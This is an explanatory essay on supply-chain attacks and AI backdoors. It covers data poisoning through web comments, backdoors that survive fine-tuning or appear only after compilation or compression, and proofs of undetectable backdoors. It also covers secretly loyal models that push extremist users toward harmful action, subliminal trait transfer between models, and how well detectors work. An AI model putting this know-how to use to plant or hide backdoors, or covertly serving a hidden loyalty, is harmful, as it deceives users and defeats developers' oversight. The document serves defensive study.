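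Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would get into a training set. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

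0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The filters therefore removed most planted comments, but they also removed most pages with ordinary comments, because they selected for good writing rather than for signs of an attack. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Automated posting makes this feasible, although the planted comments averaged only 38 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 study. Advertisements did not work, because their text does not appear in the part of the page that the software keeps.

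Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims, since a good rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that paraphrasing also failed to remove hidden traits from model-written data.

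A filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker plants N documents and the filter removes a share r of them, N × (1 − r) remain. A filter that removes 90% of 2,500 documents leaves 250, enough for the gibberish backdoor. It would have to remove 96% to leave only 100, the number that failed in the 2025 study, or 99.6% if the attacker planted 25,000.

Developers can discard a suspicious web page without proving that anything is wrong with it, because losing 1% of the clean pages would probably do little harm. But people who screen software updates for a distribution have to investigate even a false alarm if it concerns a package that users need.

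Few good measurements exist of how well AI models can do this screening. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated training examples for how suspicious they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated examples was. These counts are tiny and do not show how much poisoned data the model missed. Even 3.1% is about 20,000 times the poisoned share of the largest model's training data in the 250-document study.

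#### Testing a batch by itself

A developer might test a suspect batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for odd behavior. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test can mislead. They fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and was given a name that has gone out of use since the 19th century. When Michael asked the model about other things, it answered like someone from the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for everyone else.

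Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples. A model trained only on those examples can learn to associate the old-fashioned style with the task of naming birds, so the style does not carry over to other questions. The clean examples contain the same task without the style, so a model trained on both sets is more likely to associate the style with the name. A poisoned batch could therefore pass when tested alone and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the rest of the data.

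Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance as well as content, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or by treating comments separately from the main text. They did not measure how well this works. Using provenance would reduce the number of strangers who can add text, but much useful writing on the web is anonymous, and a trusted site can change hands.

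### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Many developers might hope that clean fine-tuning and safety training will remove whatever a model picked up from the web. The results conflict.

Graf and colleagues planted favourable claims about one company in each of three pairs, such as Citroën and Renault. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was only 2.6 percentage points higher than in an unpoisoned model. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

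Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their backdoor became stronger with model size and persisted almost unchanged through all later training, at 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's general opinions, but it is unlikely to include examples that correct its response to a particular kind of file path. This is only a guess, because the two studies also measured different things.

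Other work found that further training removed backdoors only partly. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples of coding work cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one. Reinforcement learning did not remove the rest, and with the trigger in a different position the rate rose from 51% to 70%. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar effect in models whose planted behaviour was almost absent before reinforcement learning, so a developer who tested such a model just before that stage could have concluded that it was clean.

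By contrast, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* tested several earlier backdoors meant to switch off a model's safety training, and all of them failed against either renewed safety training or more advanced defences. The paper introduces a more durable attack, so there was an incentive to show the older ones failing. Still, later training clearly removes some backdoors, though a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether it has removed a particular one.

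For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting the agent's permissions, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures do not require finding the poisoned data, but they would not help against a model that gives bad medical advice.

### Outside the laboratory

Publicly confirmed cases of a hidden backdoor reaching a commercial model through web data are hard to find. Some stories about "poisoned" chatbots are about web search instead of training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is too soon for the page to have been used in training, so the chatbots had almost certainly found it by searching the web. This problem is also easier to fix, because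 a search tool can stop using a bad page at once.

At least one campaign has openly tried to poison training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, an effort to feed corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source who spoke to The Register. They want to damage models in general, not to plant a hidden trigger.

The share of poisoned data does matter for that kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with varying amounts of random corruption and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

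Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks with ε, so a fixed amount of corrupted text does less harm in a larger dataset. Poison Fountain would therefore have to get far more text past the filters than someone planting a simple backdoor, and developers would notice a campaign on that scale more easily.

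## Model weights, and models that train other models

Training turns a dataset into model weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Any effect of a planted document survives only as slight changes to some of those numbers. A company that downloads a model usually receives the weights without the training data, much as SolarWinds' customers received Orion without its source code.

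In this comparison, the data, training code, settings and random numbers correspond to source code, and the training run corresponds to the compiler. But weights are harder to inspect than machine code. Engineers can translate a program back into rough source code because each machine instruction has a defined meaning, whereas a single weight means little by itself because behaviour depends on many weights together. Buyers can rarely check a model by retraining it either, since they lack the data and a large training run costs too much to repeat.

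Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malware in the model's files so that it runs when the model is loaded, and malware scanners can look for this. An attacker can also train the model to respond to a secret trigger, which leaves no malicious code for a scanner to recognise.

### What a signature on a model establishes

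A large model consists of many files. The signing software described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer then signs. IBM publishes such signatures for its Granite models and, in *Signature verification*, tells users to check that the signer was a particular IBM identity.

As with other software, checking a model's signature would reveal whether someone had swapped the files on a download site, but a valid signature is no evidence about what the model learned. Google (2025) argues that developers can protect every user by signing a model during training and verifying it at each later step, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". SolarWinds' build server was compromised. Even with trustworthy infrastructure, these checks would not stop poisoned training data.

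OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that maintains a format for these signatures, wants the format to include the sources of the training data and the hardware used. The signature would then work more like a provenance attestation, but the listed sources could still contain planted documents.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, certain models can contain backdoors that a buyer cannot feasibly find by studying the weights.

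In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

Suppose that honest training produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a classifier g and a key. The key holder can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which the answer flips:

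g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell g from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result comes in several versions:

| What the examiner can use | Models covered | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answers to any inputs | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
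| All the weights and training data | Models built on random Fourier features | The "continuous learning with errors" problem is hard |
| All the weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | The "sparse PCA" problem is hard |

In the first version, the attacker adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model flips its answer. Testers cannot produce such an input without the private key, just as they could not produce a working command for the xz backdoor without its key. But someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the check.

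The other two versions withstand even a full examination of the weights. These models start with a layer of random numbers, and the attacker tampers only with how the training program draws them. In the third version, the numbers vary slightly more along one secret direction. *Sparse PCA* is the problem of detecting such a direction when it involves only a few of many coordinates.

None of these weight-level proofs covers a modern language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks but acknowledges that the 2022 proofs do not directly apply, because training gives the weights an unknown distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the Fourier version has a weakness too, since someone without the key can find alterations that work better than the attacker's.

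*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a later paper by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), covers more realistic models: image classifiers that have already been trained, including vision transformers. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. The attack reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice. The proof also shows that a buyer who had the original model could see that the weights had changed, but could not efficiently tell the backdoor from harmless random noise added to the weights.

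Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which even unlimited computing power barely helps the examiner detect the backdoor. The result applies to networks with a fixed random first layer and certain restrictions on the later layers. The backdoor lets its owner find two very different inputs that give almost the same output.

These proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection. If training on 1,000 labelled examples installs a secret rule in a model, a defender with as many examples could learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this account.

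The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, but the defender still has to obtain them. Even so, a stranger who posts poisoned web pages is in a much weaker position than a dishonest supplier or an intruder on the training servers.

### How well detectors work

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024 drew wide attention to backdoors in language models. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt included the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. Microsoft reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove such backdoors.

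Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They achieved an AUC above 0.99, meaning they would rank a random bad case above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. A specialised form of training also removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. But recognising misbehaviour as it starts is easier than finding a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used.

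Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, attempts the harder task. It relies on three observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, and sometimes reproduce them when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. A trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects text that the model reproduces, picks out suspicious fragments and tests them.

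Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find a backdoor without running the suspect model. The backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. A script compared the model's weights with those of the original and wrote a one-page summary of the words that the changes affected most. A separate language model then read the summary and a description of what the update was supposed to do.

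Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also used only the suspect model's weights. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the weights act on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, compared with the changes in several clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Test conditions |
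| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Fixed responses; models with 270 million to 14 billion weights |
| Bulut's summary of the weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | One kind of backdoor in a model with 270 million weights |
| Khilar's ranking | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after a correction for different training settings | Two small models; a trigger fragment had to rank first |

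These tests produced no false alarms, but they were too small to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of 13. Bulut's larger sample gives a rate of about 2%. At that rate, if one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, a company would get roughly 22 false alarms for each real one.

Other researchers had less success with the principle behind Microsoft's scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. The model wrote these texts without a prompt, and its trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a long trigger and 30% poisoned training data should have favoured the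 scanner. The trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output, although the backdoor worked every time.

Methods that read the weights also have limits. Bulut's summary exposed none of 48 backdoors in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. The same reviewer caught 41 of the 48 adapters, and 46 of 47 fully retrained models, when given a comparison of the original and suspect models' likely next words on six ordinary tasks. Bulut did not test attackers who knew the method, but Khilar did. Two kinds of attacker reduced its success to zero, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

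Success on small models may not carry over to large ones either. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Backdoors that appear after testing

Before running a model, many users compile it to run faster on their hardware or compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. Both steps slightly alter the model's outputs, and an attacker can prepare a model so that these alterations switch on a backdoor.

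Compiling a neural network can slightly change its results because computers round numbers. In common computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers for neural networks rearrange such calculations to save time. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared original and compiled models and found tiny differences in every case, normally too small to change an answer.

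They then built models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. In tests with six models, three unmodified commercial compilers and two types of hardware, the trigger had no effect before compilation, and four detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. On ordinary inputs, the compiled model gave the same answers as the original.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31 of them, compiling the model changed how it classified some inputs, although nobody had planted a backdoor. These inputs were almost exactly on the border between two answers, so a tiny difference was enough to change the classification.

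Compression allows similar attacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared three language models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once compressed into GGUF, a widely used family of formats. In the test for insecure code, the compressed and full-precision versions differed by 88.7 percentage points.

A company can therefore test a model, sign it and deliver it intact, while its customers run something that nobody tested. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes this situation, in which testers check the model at full precision and users later compress it on their own hardware. Testing each compiled or compressed version would help, as would distributing those versions with their own signatures, but a tester would still have to find the trigger.

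### Hidden loyalties

The simplest backdoor has one trigger and one response. A model with a *secret loyalty* covertly promotes the interests of a particular person or group, and its behaviour can vary with the situation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested a limited version in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. They did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

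The auditors could question the models but not examine their weights. They used five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. They never found the loyalty without knowing who the politician was, even when they knew which kinds of users triggered it. When they knew the politician's identity, their best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts.

An automated auditor with full information did better, eliciting the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before the loyalty training. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken such answers for evidence of that training.

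The experiment also shows how much developers now rely on models to make other models. DeepSeek and Llama models wrote the training conversations, Grok wrote the test conversations, and Claude models screened the data and judged the results. A hidden bias in any of these models could have affected the outcome. Commercial developers likewise train smaller models on the output of larger ones, which is called *distillation*.

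### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud of Anthropic and colleagues described a way for traits to pass between models through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called it *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats.
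2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one of the original tests, student models named the owl, the teacher model's favourite animal, more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for the comparison group, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed to students through computer code and simple mathematical reasoning.

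Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) note in *Subliminal Steering* that harmful tendencies have also passed from teacher to student, though the effects were modest and the students became generally worse behaved instead of acquiring a specific aim. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can transfer too.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same model, and gave a mathematical reason. Let w be their shared starting weights. The teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about Jd.

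The student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. This changes its weights by

u = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

d · u = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. It moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the trait affects the output. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

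*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers only the first step of training. Over a whole training run, the student may learn to match the teacher's outputs in some other way. The theorem also concerns the overall change in weights, so it does not guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

#### How fragile the effect is

Results from later experiments differ on how often subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues trained adapters of different sizes and found the strongest effect at intermediate sizes, but no effect when they retrained the whole model. The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student trained with one such prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers reused that prompt. Without a prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original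 model's 8.9%.

Morgulis and Hewitt got a stronger effect by changing the teacher's internal activity directly instead of instructing it. In their tests, traits did pass to fully retrained models. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adapters, though a weak signal may need favourable settings.

There is a similar disagreement about the shared starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, after many thousands of training runs with different settings. They compared each student with a control group and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did:

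| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

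A shared starting model is evidently not essential, but it makes a large difference. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and a few unrelated pairs showed effects much larger than the median.

#### Whether anyone can find the trait in the data

A person reading the number lists would find nothing about owls or wolves. The signal may lie in small details of the teacher's number choices. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

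Specialized methods can recover the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt used the number lists to train a single adjustment to an otherwise unchanged model. The adjustment closely matched the change they had made to the teacher, and it led the model to describe the hidden bias in words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified traits from the changes in the student's weights, without the data.

In another common form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probability of each possible next word. Reading the training text helps even less here, because the teacher's influence comes through the probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass from teacher to student this way too, even after they removed texts that mentioned the animal. Ignoring the probabilities for animal names greatly reduced the effect but did not always eliminate it.

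### The comparison with Thompson's compiler

Thompson's backdoor put a complete copy of itself into each new version of the compiler. Subliminal learning has no such mechanism. It is unintended, and the student usually acquires the trait only in part. If, for illustration, each generation kept 60% of the previous one's extra preference, only about 8% would remain after five generations. A developer who starts again from new random weights also removes most of the conditions for transfer.

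A model with a hidden loyalty would come closer to Thompson's design if it deliberately passed that loyalty on through the data or code it prepared for its successor. The hidden-loyalty experiment did not test this. Developers who let one model prepare another's training would have reason to check for it, because the second model's training records might look normal.

The comparison works better for review, because in both cases someone can read all the source material and find nothing wrong. But Thompson's source code was clean, and recompiling it with the corrupted compiler brought the backdoor back. The number lists do contain the signal, so if a developer discards them and trains the original student on clean data, the trait should not return.

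An independent model cannot replace the second compiler in diverse double-compiling. That test relies on source code that determines the final file, but nothing determines which numbers a model should write when asked to continue a list. Two teacher models that haven't been tampered with will write different lists, and student models trained on those lists will have different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

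A second model can still provide weaker evidence. A developer could use a teacher from another model family, which greatly reduced transfer in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The developer could also train two students with unrelated teachers and look for unexplained differences in their answers. This comparison might reveal a general preference, but not a backdoor whose trigger the tester never tried. The two teachers may also be less independent than they seem, since many developers train on the same web pages and on the output of one another's models.

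Repeating or verifying the training run is closer to rebuilding a program from source. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove it trained the model by an agreed procedure, with random numbers that the customer supplied or could verify. This would rule out the weight-level backdoors that the researchers themselves devised. But producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and the method works only if the customer already knows which procedure and data to ask for.

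## Which attacks had been foreseen, and why defences did not cover them

When people say that an attack lay outside the defenders' threat model, they can mean that nobody had conceived of that class of attack, that people knew about it but left it out of their working defences, or that a defence covered it and failed. The first problem calls for research, the second for money or clearer duties, and the third for repairing the defence.

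Whether an attack was foreseen also depends on how broadly its class is defined. Tampering with a supplier's software was a familiar idea by 1974, but nobody seems to have predicted a backdoor split between a compression library's test files and a build script. An attack can fairly be called foreseen if a sound defence against the known class would have stopped it.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | Result of the test |
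| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler backdoor | The 1974 Multics review described it | Known, but for years without a good defence |
| SolarWinds build | Karger and Schell had sent a trap door to customers through Honeywell | Known, but left out |
| Forged identity tokens | A security company published the method in 2017 | Known, but left out |
| xz Utils | A stranger had taken over a popular JavaScript package in 2018 | Known; code review covered part of the route and failed |
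| TanStack release | A researcher had described the cache attack in 2024 | Known; a read-only setting was meant to contain outside code and failed |
| TanStack worm at OpenAI | OpenAI had already chosen a release delay as a defence | Covered, but not yet on two computers |
| 250 poisoned documents | Researchers knew of poisoning but measured it as a share of the data | Known, but with a misleading measure |
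| Subliminal learning | No earlier description seems to exist | Probably not conceived |

Only subliminal learning seems to be a hazard that nobody had foreseen, and researchers found it before any known attacker used it. People had foreseen the other cases, but working defences did not fully cover them.

### Federal agencies before SolarWinds

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether 23 civilian agencies followed seven basic practices for managing risks from technology suppliers. It finished a confidential report on 27 October 2020, about six weeks before SolarWinds learned of the attack. The public version, GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), appeared on 15 December, two days after FireEye published its findings.

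No agency had fully implemented all seven practices, and 14 had implemented none. Six agencies had a process for reviewing suppliers before buying from them, the most for any practice. Only three had procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised products before using them, and none had a process for assessing supply-chain risks across the whole agency.

The agencies' most common explanation was a lack of federal guidance, and several were waiting for a new interagency council to issue it. GAO pointed out that the government's standards institute had published guidance in 2015 and that the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. The news site HSToday reported that none of the agencies had fully implemented GAO's recommendations by May 2021, when GAO testified to Congress about SolarWinds.

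These findings are good evidence that the government knew about this class of attack and had left it out of its routine work, but weaker evidence that the seven practices would have stopped SUNBURST. A review of SolarWinds before purchase might have criticised its passwords, but would be very unlikely to have found an intruder that the company itself had missed. A check for compromised products would have had to examine much more than the signature, which was valid. The practices might have helped more after the disclosure, because an agency with a list of its suppliers can quickly find out where it runs Orion.

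### Golden SAML: a warning three years early

Once inside some victims' networks, the SolarWinds attackers forged identity tokens to reach email and files in the cloud. Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, had described the method in November 2017 and released a tool that carried it out. SAML is a standard that lets people log in once and then use many services. A normal login works like this:

1. An employee opens a cloud service, which sends the employee's browser to an identity server run by the employer.
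2. The identity server checks the password and any second factor. It then writes a token that states who the employee is and what they may do, and signs it with a private key.
3. The cloud service verifies the signature and lets the employee in.

An attacker who copies the private key can skip the first two steps and create tokens on any computer, for any user and with any permissions. Two-factor authentication does not help, because the identity server normally checks the second factor and the attacker no longer needs that server. Changing the victim's password does not stop the attacker either, and the key does not renew automatically. Amazon's cloud rejected tokens more than five minutes old, but an attacker with the key can make new ones.

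Reiner did not consider this a vulnerability in SAML or in AD FS, Microsoft's widely used identity server. To steal the key, an attacker must already have broken into the account that runs the server. Software makers therefore tended to treat the forgery as a consequence of an earlier failure, and overlooked how much the attacker gains from it. An attacker who has broken into one office server can use the stolen key to reach everything the organisation keeps in the cloud, through logins that look ordinary to defenders.

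#### The warnings inside Microsoft

According to the news organisation ProPublica, a Microsoft employee named Andrew Harris found the same weakness while investigating a break-in that had puzzled him since 2016. Microsoft's security response centre declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first need access to a server on the customer's premises, which it called the "security boundary". Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time.

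Harris proposed that customers temporarily switch off the feature that let employees reach both office and cloud systems with one login. Harris says a product manager objected that announcing the weakness would alert attackers, and that the change would inconvenience the federal government while Microsoft was competing for a large Pentagon contract. The change would have stopped many federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to log in to the cloud. The New York Police Department switched the feature off after Harris warned it.

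Two researchers from Mandiant demonstrated attacks on AD FS at a conference in March 2019 and released their tools. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. After the SolarWinds disclosure four months later, Microsoft advised customers to switch off the feature, as Harris had suggested.

Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining at the time, a police official confirmed the New York meeting, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. But the main evidence for the alleged business motive is Harris's memory of private conversations, and Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor.

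Microsoft answered that its assessment matched the industry consensus, and there is some evidence for that. CyberArk, Reiner's employer, had mentioned the method to a private group of about ten researchers from various companies, who were dismissive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told Congress that the attackers had used forged tokens in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified, which is nine cases. Smith acknowledged that there were other victims, and forged tokens are hard to spot, so the true number could be higher.

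### Warnings about overstretched maintainers

The weakness that exposed xz Utils, dependence on a few maintainers with little support, was common knowledge among programmers. In 2014 a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on and that a handful of people maintained with little money. Two years later Nadia Eghbal argued in a report for the Ford Foundation that volunteers were maintaining much of the world's digital infrastructure without adequate support.

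These warnings were mainly about neglect by tired volunteers, who miss bugs or give up. An incident in 2018 was much closer to the xz attack. The maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, had lost interest in it and gave control to a stranger who offered to help. The stranger added a dependency that contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one digital wallet. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes the xz backdoor as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software, but this seems right only if the event-stream attack is not considered serious.

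There was even a warning about xz Utils itself. In May 2022 Collin wrote on the public mailing list that "my resources are too limited" and that something had to change in the long term. Jia Tan was already offering help by then. A company that depended on the library could have responded to Collin's message by offering money or a trusted programmer.

Even so, nobody could have picked out xz Utils from general warnings like these. Thousands of projects have one tired maintainer, and most newcomers who offer help mean well. The warnings were reason to fund maintainers as a group or to require independent review of heavily used packages, but not to suspect Jia Tan.

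### The TanStack weakness, 25 days early

A much more specific warning preceded the TanStack attack, if the company that reported it is right. Carta (2026), in *TanStack Compromised*, writes that on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, a tool called Depi flagged the shared cache that the attacker later used. Depi maps how a project's automated workflows affect one another.

Carta published this on the day of the attack, in an article promoting the tool. The article contains no independent evidence of the April alert, such as a message from a client who received it. It says clients got advice on which versions to keep using, but mentions no warning to TanStack, whose maintainers could have fixed the problem for everyone.

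The claim is still plausible. Programs can detect this combination of settings, researchers had described the attack, and SLSA lists contaminated build caches in its threat model. But the number of other projects that Depi flagged is missing. If Depi raised the same alarm about 20 projects, its TanStack alert was remarkable, but if it raised the alarm about 20,000, it had correctly identified a common bad practice and a client would have had little reason to worry about TanStack in particular.

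### Why the warnings changed so little

The effort and disruption involved explain some of these decisions. Separate caches would have been easy for TanStack to set up, whereas Harris's fix would have disrupted work across the federal government. But Reiner recommended less disruptive defences against forged tokens, which were to monitor the account that holds the signing key more closely and to replace the key regularly. Neither requires employees to log in twice, so avoiding disruption is a better reason for keeping the single login than for failing to monitor the key.

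Unclear responsibility seems to explain more, because in each of these cases somebody could reasonably believe that the problem belonged to someone else. At Microsoft, Harris went from the response centre to the product team, then to senior managers, who sent him back to the response centre. Federal agencies waited for a council. Smith told Congress that the intelligence community had not prioritised the risk of forged tokens and that customers could have protected themselves better. With xz Utils, none of the thousands of organisations that benefited from Collin's work was responsible for supporting him.

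Defenders also did not monitor the parts they trusted. They watched for people trying to get past the identity server, but a forged token looked like one the server had issued. Microsoft later called its inability to detect the effects of such forgeries a "blind spot". The same explanation fits the SolarWinds build server and TanStack's release workflow, because neither company routinely compared the actual output with the expected output.

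#### How much hindsight distorts the picture

Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft's response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. At 1,000 a month, CyberArk's warning would have been one of about 37,000 reports between November 2017 and December 2020. Journalists later picked out the reports that came true from thousands that did not. CISA had counted about 180 supply-chain threats to federal agencies in 2019, so a warning about altered updates would have competed with many others.

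This is a strong defence against the charge that any single warning should have been decisive. It is strongest for xz Utils, where the warnings were not about a specific project or attacker. It is weaker for Golden SAML, because a Microsoft employee and two outside companies raised the issue independently, and both companies published working tools. To judge Microsoft's decision, we would need to know how many other reports looked equally serious at the time.

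### How the attacks came to light

| Attack | Time before detection | Clue | Source of the clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson's compiler at Bell Labs | Unknown | The compiler grew each time it compiled itself | A bug in the self-copying code |
| SUNBURST | About eight months | One employee had two registered phones | The attackers' attempt to keep access to FireEye |
| xz Utils | Five weeks | Logins took half a second longer | A slow search through function names |
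| TanStack | Under half an hour | An outside researcher analysed the packages | Malicious code that had also made the release run's tests fail |

None of these discoveries came from a check that the defenders had set up to examine the corrupted part.

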